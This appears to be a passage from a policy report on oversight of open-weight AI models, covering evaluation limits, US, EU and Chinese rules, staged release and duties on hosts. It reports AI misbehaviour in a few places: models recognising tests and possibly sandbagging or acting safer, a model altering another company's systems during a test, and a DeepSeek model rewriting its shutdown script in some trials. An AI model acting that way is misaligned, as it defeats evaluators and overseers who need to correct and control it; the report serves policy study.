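A worst-case study would not fit in the time available. For gpt-oss, OpenAI allowed up to 14 business days just to act on reviewers' recommendations. Outside testers would also need the weights, or a fine-tuning service from the developer, before they could start.

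### What limits the pace

Testers with hosted access can measure a model's current abilities, but they cannot examine its internal workings or retrain it freely. Hosted access may also discourage them from using private benchmarks, because the developer may keep the questions sent to its servers. MacCarthy notes that the American review framework apparently excludes open-weight models. The framework gives testers no regular way to get the weights early.

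The two kinds of test differ even more in computing cost. Ten runs of the network attack cost about $460 at the price UK AISI gave for GLM-5.2. OpenAI's hypothetical attacker could spend more than two thousand times that on training alone. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 3 trillion parameters, roughly 25 times as many as gpt-oss-120b, so a comparable study of it would probably cost much more than the one in 2025. Casper and colleagues name computing cost as a particular obstacle to testing modified models on a large scale.

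Staff are also limited. The RAND review covered 37 families in 16 months, or about 2.3 a month. CAISI had completed just over 40 evaluations, including those of closed models, by May 2026. If it did most of them after its first agreements with companies in August 2024, it averaged about two a month. At that rate, testing each new open-weight family once would have taken all of CAISI's capacity. Modified copies add thousands more models, and Casper and colleagues report that even Hugging Face struggles to find the ones that break its rules.

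Most of these models don't need a full evaluation. Tse and colleagues would reserve the most intensive testing and outside audits for open-weight models that exceed the closed frontier, use standard tests for those that match it, and apply lighter checks to those well behind. Only four of the models in the timeline came out between June and November 2026, so two government institutes could plausibly keep up, at least with tests of the released versions.

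However, tests become less useful as models improve. By 2025, o3 had beaten expert scores on three of the four biology tests that OpenAI used to judge its risk, so METR concentrated on the fourth. Four closed models had completed the 32-step network attack before Kimi K3 did, and by December UK AISI had moved to new networks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had already completed the hardest of these. Specialists have to build each replacement test by hand, then run older models on it so that they can be compared with newer ones.

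Models are also harder to evaluate if they can tell when they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes evidence that frontier models can reliably distinguish tests from real use and that some reason about how to respond. A model might deliberately score badly or behave more safely than it would elsewhere, and more attempts would not help if it held back every time.

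Open weights help testers because they can train the model towards a task and see whether hidden ability appears. Tse and colleagues consider such tests a better guide to the worst case than questions and answers alone, which can only show the minimum a model can do. However, testers usually get the weights only when they are released to everyone.

Even a good test may not establish that a model is safe. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) cites the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told the Canadian parliament in February 2026 that current tests can reveal that a model is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". That month Anthropic acknowledged that, after extensive testing, it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic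 could keep monitoring that model after release, but a developer with similar doubts about an open-weight model could not undo its release.

### Testing without the power to stop a release

UK AISI and CAISI could not have stopped Moonshot from publishing Kimi K3, whatever they found. Zhang observes that British and American government bodies recognise that restricting the release of open weights is one of the strongest safeguards, but that there is no clear procedure for deciding when to use it. For now, evaluators can only use their findings to persuade the developer or warn everyone else.

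Persuasion has the best chance of working while the weights are still private. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* proposes that developers widen access in stages, such as a monitored service, fine-tuning on the developer's machines and early access for vetted defenders, and move to the next stage only when the evidence supports it. An outside test could supply some of that evidence. Kimi K3's results put it far behind the best closed models, which gave Moonshot little reason to hold back. The case therefore does not show what the company would have done if the results had been more concerning.

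A short delay also helps defenders only a little. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, the model had already helped security teams find 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects. Z.ai had disclosed 53 of them and was keeping the other 2,383 secret, according to news.baeke.info. It released the weights two weeks later. The median organisation in Verizon's study took 43 days to install a patch fully, so most of these flaws were probably still unpatched when anyone could download the model that had helped find them.

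Once the weights are public, defenders can still use the results to decide what to fix first. In July, the Kimi K3 assessment showed that an open-weight model might get through a small, poorly defended network, but could not yet take full control of a target through any of the 41 browser flaws, so securing the network was more urgent. Repeated tests over a longer period also help with forecasting. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to reach the hacking abilities of today's best closed models in 2027, according to Martin.

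Such advice goes out of date quickly. Twenty-two days after the Kimi K3 assessment, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which scored 54.4% on the benchmark where Kimi had scored 32%. A defender still relying on the July results when GLM-5.3's weights came out at the end of August would have seriously underestimated how capable a model attackers could download.

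## Ways to extend oversight to open-weight models

British and American testers had results for Kimi K3 four days before its weights were due in July 2026, but they could not have stopped the release. Several existing and proposed rules would let someone act on such results. Before release, a rule needs to apply only to the developer, because nobody else has the weights. After release, it has to cover hosting companies and users, or protect the people and systems that someone misusing the model might attack.

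### Government review before release

The most direct option is to subject open-weight models to the same government review as closed ones, which the August 2026 framework does not do. In *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei (2026) denied that Anthropic had ever wanted to ban open weights. But he wants every model, open or closed, to undergo mandatory safety tests before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026). He also argued that banning Chinese models would not address his main worry, that an authoritarian government might build more powerful AI than the United States has and use it for military superiority or repression. Such a government could do this without publishing the weights.

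MacCarthy argues that pre-deployment review should include open models, citing Meta as an example. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 altered another company's systems during a test, and Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy sees no reason why that business decision should exempt the newer model from the tests that the older one needed. The argument is strongest for accidents, since an agent can break into the wrong system regardless of who holds its weights.

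Much of the opposition concerns bans. The industry letter of July 24 started with 25 companies and organisations, and more than a hundred others had joined by the time Astral Codex Ten published *Open Questions On Open Weights*. Microsoft and the other signatories concede the risks but argue that a ban is the wrong response. Harry Godfrey, who runs the Little Tech Association, a group of nearly 200 start-ups and other small technology firms, called a ban "an existential threat to hundreds of companies" that use open models.

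How much mandatory testing would differ from a ban on open-weight models depends mostly on where the government set the threshold. MacCarthy thinks the industry campaign went too far when it also helped win an exemption from testing, but accepts that a model that failed a mandatory test would have to be banned. Astral Codex Ten therefore found Amodei's position ambiguous. He supports open-weight models without dangerous capabilities, but the industry expected open-weight models to have dangerous hacking capabilities within a year. UK AISI has since found Kimi K3.1 Pro comparable to Mythos 5 at hacking, so a strict test could already block the best open-weight model.

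Testing an open-weight model can be useful even though anyone can remove its safeguards, because testers can examine the model with its safeguards off. If the unprotected model cannot plan an attack, it matters little that users can remove its refusals. MacCarthy answers those who call such testing pointless by arguing that people can also strip safeguards from closed models, through fine-tuning or distillation, and that nobody takes this as a reason to leave safeguards out. This argument is weak, because only the developer of a closed model can repair a safeguard for everyone.

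Critics also doubt that a government could enforce a ban on a model that failed review. The reporter Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes, argues that published weights spread worldwide within minutes, so an American ban would stop only legitimate companies and researchers. MacCarthy compares this to the claim that gun laws disarm only the law-abiding, and points out that most people get weights from platforms such as Hugging Face or run them on servers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft. American law can reach all of these companies, and a ban would make a dangerous model as unattractive to ordinary businesses as anything else on the dark web.

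That is probably true of ordinary businesses, which want a supplier they can sue, but it is less convincing for a criminal group, which could download the files from a foreign site and run them on its own machines. MacCarthy concedes that facilities and companies outside American jurisdiction are the real difficulty.

### Whether review would favour Chinese models

The most influential objection in Washington is that American rules would bind American developers and leave the market to Chinese ones. The best open-weight models are already Chinese. When Thinking Machines announced Inkling 2 Small on November 5, 2026, Artificial Analysis calculated in *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026) that it would become the strongest open-weight model from outside China once the company published the weights. The model scored 31 on Artificial Analysis' index, the same as Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash,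 which is not one of the strongest closed models.

According to Raschka's figures, Amazon's Ergo was 111 days further behind the closed frontier than Kimi K3.1 Pro when each model's weights were released. A 30-day review of American open-weight models would have increased that gap by about a quarter, to 141 days. The delay would matter, especially to a start-up that needs customers soon. But the August framework exempted American open-weight models, so government review does not explain the 111-day gap, and keeping the exemption will not close it.

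Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House adviser on AI, told Axios that exempting open-weight models from review could give Chinese open-source companies a "boost", since they can enter the American market freely while American closed models wait for review. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought the administration seemed more afraid of a few closed companies dominating AI than of Chinese competition. Extending review to American open-weight models would give Chinese models the same advantage over those too, unless the rule also covered foreign developers.

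The main proposals for mandatory review would include open-weight models. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton 2026), a memo for the centre-left think tank Third Way, would cover any laboratory that wants to release a frontier model in the United States, and would block the release of any model that failed. It defines the frontier by amount of training and by capability. MacCarthy would make compliance a condition of access to the American market for all models, foreign and domestic.

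Market access gives Washington some influence over Chinese developers, because many American companies use their models and the developers also sell hosted services. But a developer earns little or nothing when an American host runs its free weights, so losing those hosts may hurt its reputation more than its income. The developer could also publish the weights in China without asking to enter the American market. The rule would then keep the model off American hosting services, but users could still download it.

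The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, from October 2026, proposes competing with Chinese models instead. Leading American developers have asked Congress for an antitrust safe harbour, which would let rivals cooperate against security threats such as the theft and distillation of their models. In return, they would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule. Customers who now choose Qwen or DeepSeek because American releases are occasional and unpredictable could then plan around an American alternative.

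The proposal would still require each of these models to pass an independent risk evaluation first. Its main weakness is that it binds only companies that want the safe harbour. A company that had promised a model by a certain date would also have a reason to hurry the evaluation.

Officials were still considering extending the August framework to open-weight models when they presented it. Mitchell notes that Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia is a leading American developer of such models, had met President Trump, the Treasury Secretary and the Commerce Secretary the week before.

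### Bills in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026 and introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. Both bills would rely on private auditors, called independent verification organisations. Under the FRONTIER Act, an auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then order the developer to suspend or restrict the model, even during development.

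Sexton's account of the bills mentions no separate treatment of open weights. If the emergency power applied to them in the same way, an order could stop a developer from publishing weights it still held. After publication, an order could make American hosts withdraw the model but could not recall copies already downloaded. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 both became downloadable when their developers announced them, so an auditor who began work that day would have been too late to prevent publication.

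Sexton criticises the bills because neither requires anyone to decide, before a model is released, whether to block it. An emergency order after release can partly fill this gap for closed models, as the withdrawal of Fable 5 showed, but nothing can replace a decision before release for open-weight models. A law that treated both kinds of model identically could therefore protect people much less well from open-weight ones.

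Money is another constraint. Sexton considers CAISI's $15 million budget too small for systematic testing even of closed models. The original draft of the Great American AI Act called for at least $100 million a year. Private auditors could take on some of the work, but the companies they audit would pay them, and Sexton warns that badly designed rules could lead auditors to approve models without properly checking them.

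### European law

The European Union already imposes legal duties on developers of open-weight models. Since August 2, 2025, its AI Act has applied to general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks. The Act exempts models released under a free and open-source licence from some documentation duties, unless they pose "systemic risk", its term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models.

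The Act presumes systemic risk when a developer has used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train a model. A common estimate of training compute multiplies the number of parameters active for each token by the number of training tokens, and then by six. Inkling 2 Small has 594 billion parameters but uses only 17 billion at a time, according to Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026). If the company trained it on 40 trillion tokens, an invented figure, the initial training took

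$$6 \times (1.7 \times 10^{10}) \times (4 \times 10^{13}) \approx 4 \times 10^{24}$$

operations, less than half the threshold. Later training would add to the total. Efficient models can therefore be quite capable and still fall below the line, although the European Commission can also designate a model for other reasons, such as its abilities or number of users.

A developer whose model poses systemic risk must evaluate it, including by attacking its safeguards, and must reduce the risks it finds. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Publishing the weights does not remove these duties. The European Commission (2025) offers the safety chapter of a voluntary code of practice as one way to comply. Developers that do not sign the code, such as Meta, which declined in 2025, must show compliance another way.

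The code also releases a developer from its commitments to protect a model from theft if at least one open-weight model is more capable. This is marginal-risk reasoning, since a thief gains little by stealing a model weaker than one available for free. As open-weight models improve, the exemption covers more closed models.

Companies that alter an open-weight model can take on duties too. Tse and colleagues explain that under the European rules, someone who significantly changes a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk becomes its provider. This rule could cover a company that retrains a model extensively and sells the result, but it is unlikely to reach an anonymous person who uploads a version with its refusals removed.

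The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can demand information, test a model itself, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw the model from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025. It is unclear whether the Commission has used these powers against a developer of open weights.

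The European rules cover foreign developers that offer models in the EU, so they are broader than the American framework. But they leave testing and the release decision to the developer, so they would not have given European officials a chance to examine Kimi K3 before its release. The Commission may also struggle to collect a fine from a company with no offices or assets in Europe, and withdrawing a model from the market leaves private copies in use.

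### Staged release

A developer can keep control for longer by releasing a model in stages and publishing the weights only at the end. Özcan and colleagues had already proposed tying each degree of openness to demonstrated safety instead of treating openness as a goal in itself. Thinking Machines wants the developer to consider both what harm the model could do if misused and how well society could defend itself. A model too dangerous to publish today might become acceptable once defences improve.

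The stage when customers can fine-tune the model on the developer's machines is particularly useful to outside testers. They can find out how much a dangerous ability increases with fine-tuning while the developer still has the only copy of the weights and can cancel the release.

Before releasing the first Inkling models, Thinking Machines gave four outside organisations early access. Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, FAR.AI covered weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage. Thinking Machines also fine-tuned the models to bring out their most harmful capabilities.

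The company behind Inkling 2 Small released it in stages. On November 5, 2026, the company offered the model through its own service, including for fine-tuning, and planned to publish the weights the following week, after outside safety tests. A week may be enough to catch a serious problem in a model well behind the frontier. But staging a release is also meant to give defenders time to learn what the model can do and fix the weaknesses it finds, and a week is much too short for that.

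Staged release depends on the developer's willingness to stop. A company that has announced a release date for the weights will disappoint customers if it delays, and a rival may publish a similar model in the meantime. According to the proposal, the developer must also move through the stages quickly enough for the lessons to stay relevant, so proceeding more cautiously can make those lessons less useful.

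### The Chinese industry framework

In November 2026, Tse and colleagues, with Z.AI as a partner, published a framework that developers can use to choose between these forms of release. It begins with "red lines", outcomes that are never acceptable, and "yellow lines", early signs that a model is approaching one. The developer then considers four things together: where and how people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it enables them to do, and how well society can withstand the harm.

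The threshold for releasing a model's weights can depend on society's defences against misuse. Suppose two countries receive the same model, but only one requires companies that make synthetic DNA to check orders for dangerous sequences. The model could be acceptable in that country and too dangerous in the other. But weights published in one country are available in both, so a careful developer would have to judge by the weaker defences.

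The assessment puts a model into one of three zones. The developer may publish the weights of a green-zone model if altered versions would also be acceptably safe. For a yellow-zone model, the developer should use staged release, give access to vetted researchers, or offer a hosted service while studying whether to publish. The developer suspends the release of a red-zone model. If a model moves into the red zone after its weights are public, the framework can recommend only measures that hosting platforms and others could take.

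Z.AI had already held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks, which the framework cites as an example of the middle course. Developers keep a lot of discretion under the framework. Tse and colleagues recommend judging the four factors together, without a separate pass mark for each, so two honest companies could put the same model in different zones. No regulator checks the result, and a company can ignore the framework.

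### DeepSeek's release policy

On December 3, 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy, which ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes as China's first frontier risk policy designed specifically for open-weight release. DeepSeek will decide separately whether to offer a model online and whether to publish its weights, so a model judged safe enough for its website will not automatically be approved for download.

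According to Zhao (2026), in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”*, DeepSeek asks what each model can do, whether it tends to use that ability, and whether the safeguards available in a given channel reduce the risk enough. It asks these questions about cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Tse and colleagues had not examined loss of control because they saw no substantial evidence that open release made it worse.

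In each area, DeepSeek then compares the model with the strongest open-weight model and the leading closed models that outsiders can use. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* describes the three resulting tiers.

| Tier | Ability in the risk area | What DeepSeek requires before it publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | An ordinary safety assessment |
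| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the closed frontier | A red-line analysis, measures to reduce the risk, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to the closed frontier | Committee approval and written evidence of a sufficient safety margin below the red lines |

Rating each area separately is sensible because a model with mediocre average scores can still be the best available at hacking. The policy also requires tests without the filters that DeepSeek runs on its own servers. Concordia AI had recently found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its shutdown script in 12% of cases with the provider's filters and in 40% without them.

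OpenAI tested gpt-oss by retraining it for harmful tasks, as Tse and colleagues recommend. Published accounts of DeepSeek's policy describe only removing filters, which is a milder test.

A more basic weakness is that the tiers are relative. Suppose the strongest open-weight model scores 60 on a hacking test and the closed frontier is 75. A DeepSeek model that scores 65 is in L2 and needs the committee's approval. If another company then releases an open-weight model that scores 70, the DeepSeek model drops to L1, although it is as dangerous as before. Total risk can therefore rise gradually, as with other judgements based on marginal risk. The red-line analysis would provide a fixed limit, but DeepSeek requires it only from L2 upwards.

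The committee must have at least seven members, from departments such as security, law, policy and product, and may invite outside experts. DeepSeek also promises to keep the teams that evaluate models independent of those that release them, and to explain in each model's documentation why it published the weights. But it relies on expert judgement rather than fixed numerical limits, and has not promised to publish its full safety analyses. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, doubts whether companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with profit.

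The policy is still significant because it comes from a company outside the reach of American review. If DeepSeek follows it, a model that matches the best closed models at hacking will get more scrutiny before release than an American open-weight model gets under the August framework. The first real test will come when DeepSeek wants to publish an L3 model that a competitor is about to match.

### What the Chinese government requires

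The Chinese government could impose binding limits on companies. So far its rules concentrate on AI services for the public, which companies must register. These rules may not cover a company that only publishes weights. MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that also publishes news, put the number of registered tools at 3,739 in April 2025 and described concerns that exemptions for open-source AI were too vague.

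The national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, has addressed open weights more directly. Tse and colleagues report that its AI safety framework calls on developers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, warn users of the risks and specify prohibited uses. These are recommendations, and prohibiting a use does little to stop someone who intends to ignore the prohibition.

The Chinese government might go further and restrict releases itself. In the South China Morning Post article *China weighs open-weight AI’s security risks against national tech innovation strategy* (Shen, 2026), Mark Witzke, who studies technology policy at the University of California San Diego, said China might conclude that models with the abilities of Mythos are too dangerous to release, "especially in open form". But open weights have also helped Chinese companies win users around the world, so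 a restriction would do serious economic and political harm. Witzke spoke in July, before DeepSeek and Z.AI adopted their own procedures, which may make government action less likely or give officials a model for it.

A Chinese restriction would apply to the developers that American law reaches least, while control is still possible. MacCarthy therefore emphasises cooperation between the American and Chinese governments, which already work together against child-abuse networks and online scam centres. MacCarthy hoped that AI safety talks due to start in September 2026 would lead to similar cooperation on narrow technical risks. An agreement on testing for biological weapons would be easier to reach than one on hacking, because both governments use hacking themselves.

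### Duties on hosts and platforms

Once weights are public, the easiest way to restore some control is through the companies that host the models. Tse and colleagues argue that responsibility for checking customers' identities and monitoring use has to move from the developer to hosts and download platforms. A law could require hosts to block biological-weapons requests, report serious abuse and share warnings about customers they have banned. The law would apply equally to Chinese and American models on the same servers.

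The White House considered a stricter rule in 2025. Axios describes a possible executive order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. No host can honestly guarantee that a model has no hidden flaws. Large cloud companies might accept the liability and charge for it, while smaller ones would probably stop hosting the models.

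Strict duties on hosts could also drive users to private copies. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that hosts receive 100 requests and check 25. If a new law makes them check three-quarters of requests and 20 requests move to private machines, hosts check 60 of the remaining 80. They would check fewer than before only if more than two-thirds of the requests moved. But customers with something to hide are the most likely to leave, so even a large rise in checks might catch few serious misusers.

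Download platforms can delete a model and look for copies. Researchers have developed fingerprints that help identify which original a modified model came from, so a platform could recognise a banned model under a new name. Tse and colleagues caution that people can defeat these fingerprints with some effort, and that restrictions on an original model often disappear when someone uploads an altered version. These measures don't work on files that people exchange privately.

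Renting an ordinary cloud server is an intermediate case. The cloud company knows who pays and how much computing power they use, but it normally does not inspect the programs they run. Requiring cloud companies to verify large customers might help investigators after an attack, but the companies still would not know whether a customer was running Kimi for medical research or for an intrusion.

### Procurement bans and sanctions

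Governments can also refuse to buy or use certain models. Texas, New York and Virginia banned DeepSeek's app from state-owned devices in early 2025. One reason for such bans, as CSIS's *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek* explains, is that the app sends data to China, where the law requires companies to cooperate with intelligence agencies. This concern does not apply to running DeepSeek's weights on a server in Texas, which need not involve sending any data to China.

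Other concerns apply wherever the model runs. The Manhattan Institute cites tests in which Chinese models were much easier to manipulate than American ones, and several wrote less secure code depending on who the user was. A government worried about these flaws should test the weights or ban them too. It can enforce a ban on self-run copies only in its own offices and, through contracts, among its suppliers.

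Sanctions put pressure on the developer. The Commerce Department has considered adding Chinese AI companies to the Entity List, which restricts what others may supply to a listed company without a licence. Axios says listing them would effectively cut off American access to their models, but Z.ai's case suggests a weaker effect. The department listed Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, in January 2025, yet customers of OpenRouter, an American service, quickly took up Z.ai's new GLM-5.2 in June 2026. Downloading published weights supplies nothing to the developer, so listing can make its next model harder to build but doesn't prevent anyone from using the current one.

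Axios also reports that the National Security Agency and the White House cyber office considered a public warning against Chinese models. A warning might persuade cautious companies, particularly banks and defence contractors, to avoid them, but people who want an unmonitored model for a crime would ignore it.

### Defences against private copies

Duties placed on hosts, buyers or developers don't give anyone control over a copy of a model on a private machine. The remaining protections have to guard against the harm itself, as DNA screening and software patches do. Prosecutors can also charge an attacker without knowing which model the attacker used.

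Tse and colleagues add that open weights can strengthen such defences by giving local defenders tools they can adapt. But these defences are slow and expensive, and they protect poorly against unforeseen attacks. They also give developers who overestimate how well prepared society is an excuse to publish sooner.

The table below compares the options. "Hosted" covers copies on commercial services, and "self-run" covers copies on private machines. The last column also applies to an American open-weight model once someone downloads it and runs it privately.

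| Option | US closed models | US open-weight models | Foreign open-weight models, hosted | Foreign open-weight models, self-run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary US review, as of August 2026 | Yes, if the developer takes part | No | No | No |
| Mandatory US review of all models | Yes | Yes, before release | Yes, on US hosts | No, if the developer publishes abroad |
| EU AI Act | Yes, if offered in the EU and powerful enough | The same | The same, but harder to enforce against the developer | Only through the developer's duties before release |
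| Developers' staged release | Yes, by choice | Yes, by choice | Yes, by choice, before release | Only by delaying or withholding the weights |
| Duties on hosts and platforms | Yes, on partners' services | Yes, on hosted copies | Yes, where the law applies | No, beyond making downloads harder |
| Procurement bans | Government bodies and suppliers | Government bodies and suppliers | Government bodies and suppliers | Government bodies and suppliers |
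| Sanctions on foreign developers | No | No | Partly, if hosts withdraw the model | No effect on existing copies |
| Stronger defences in society | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
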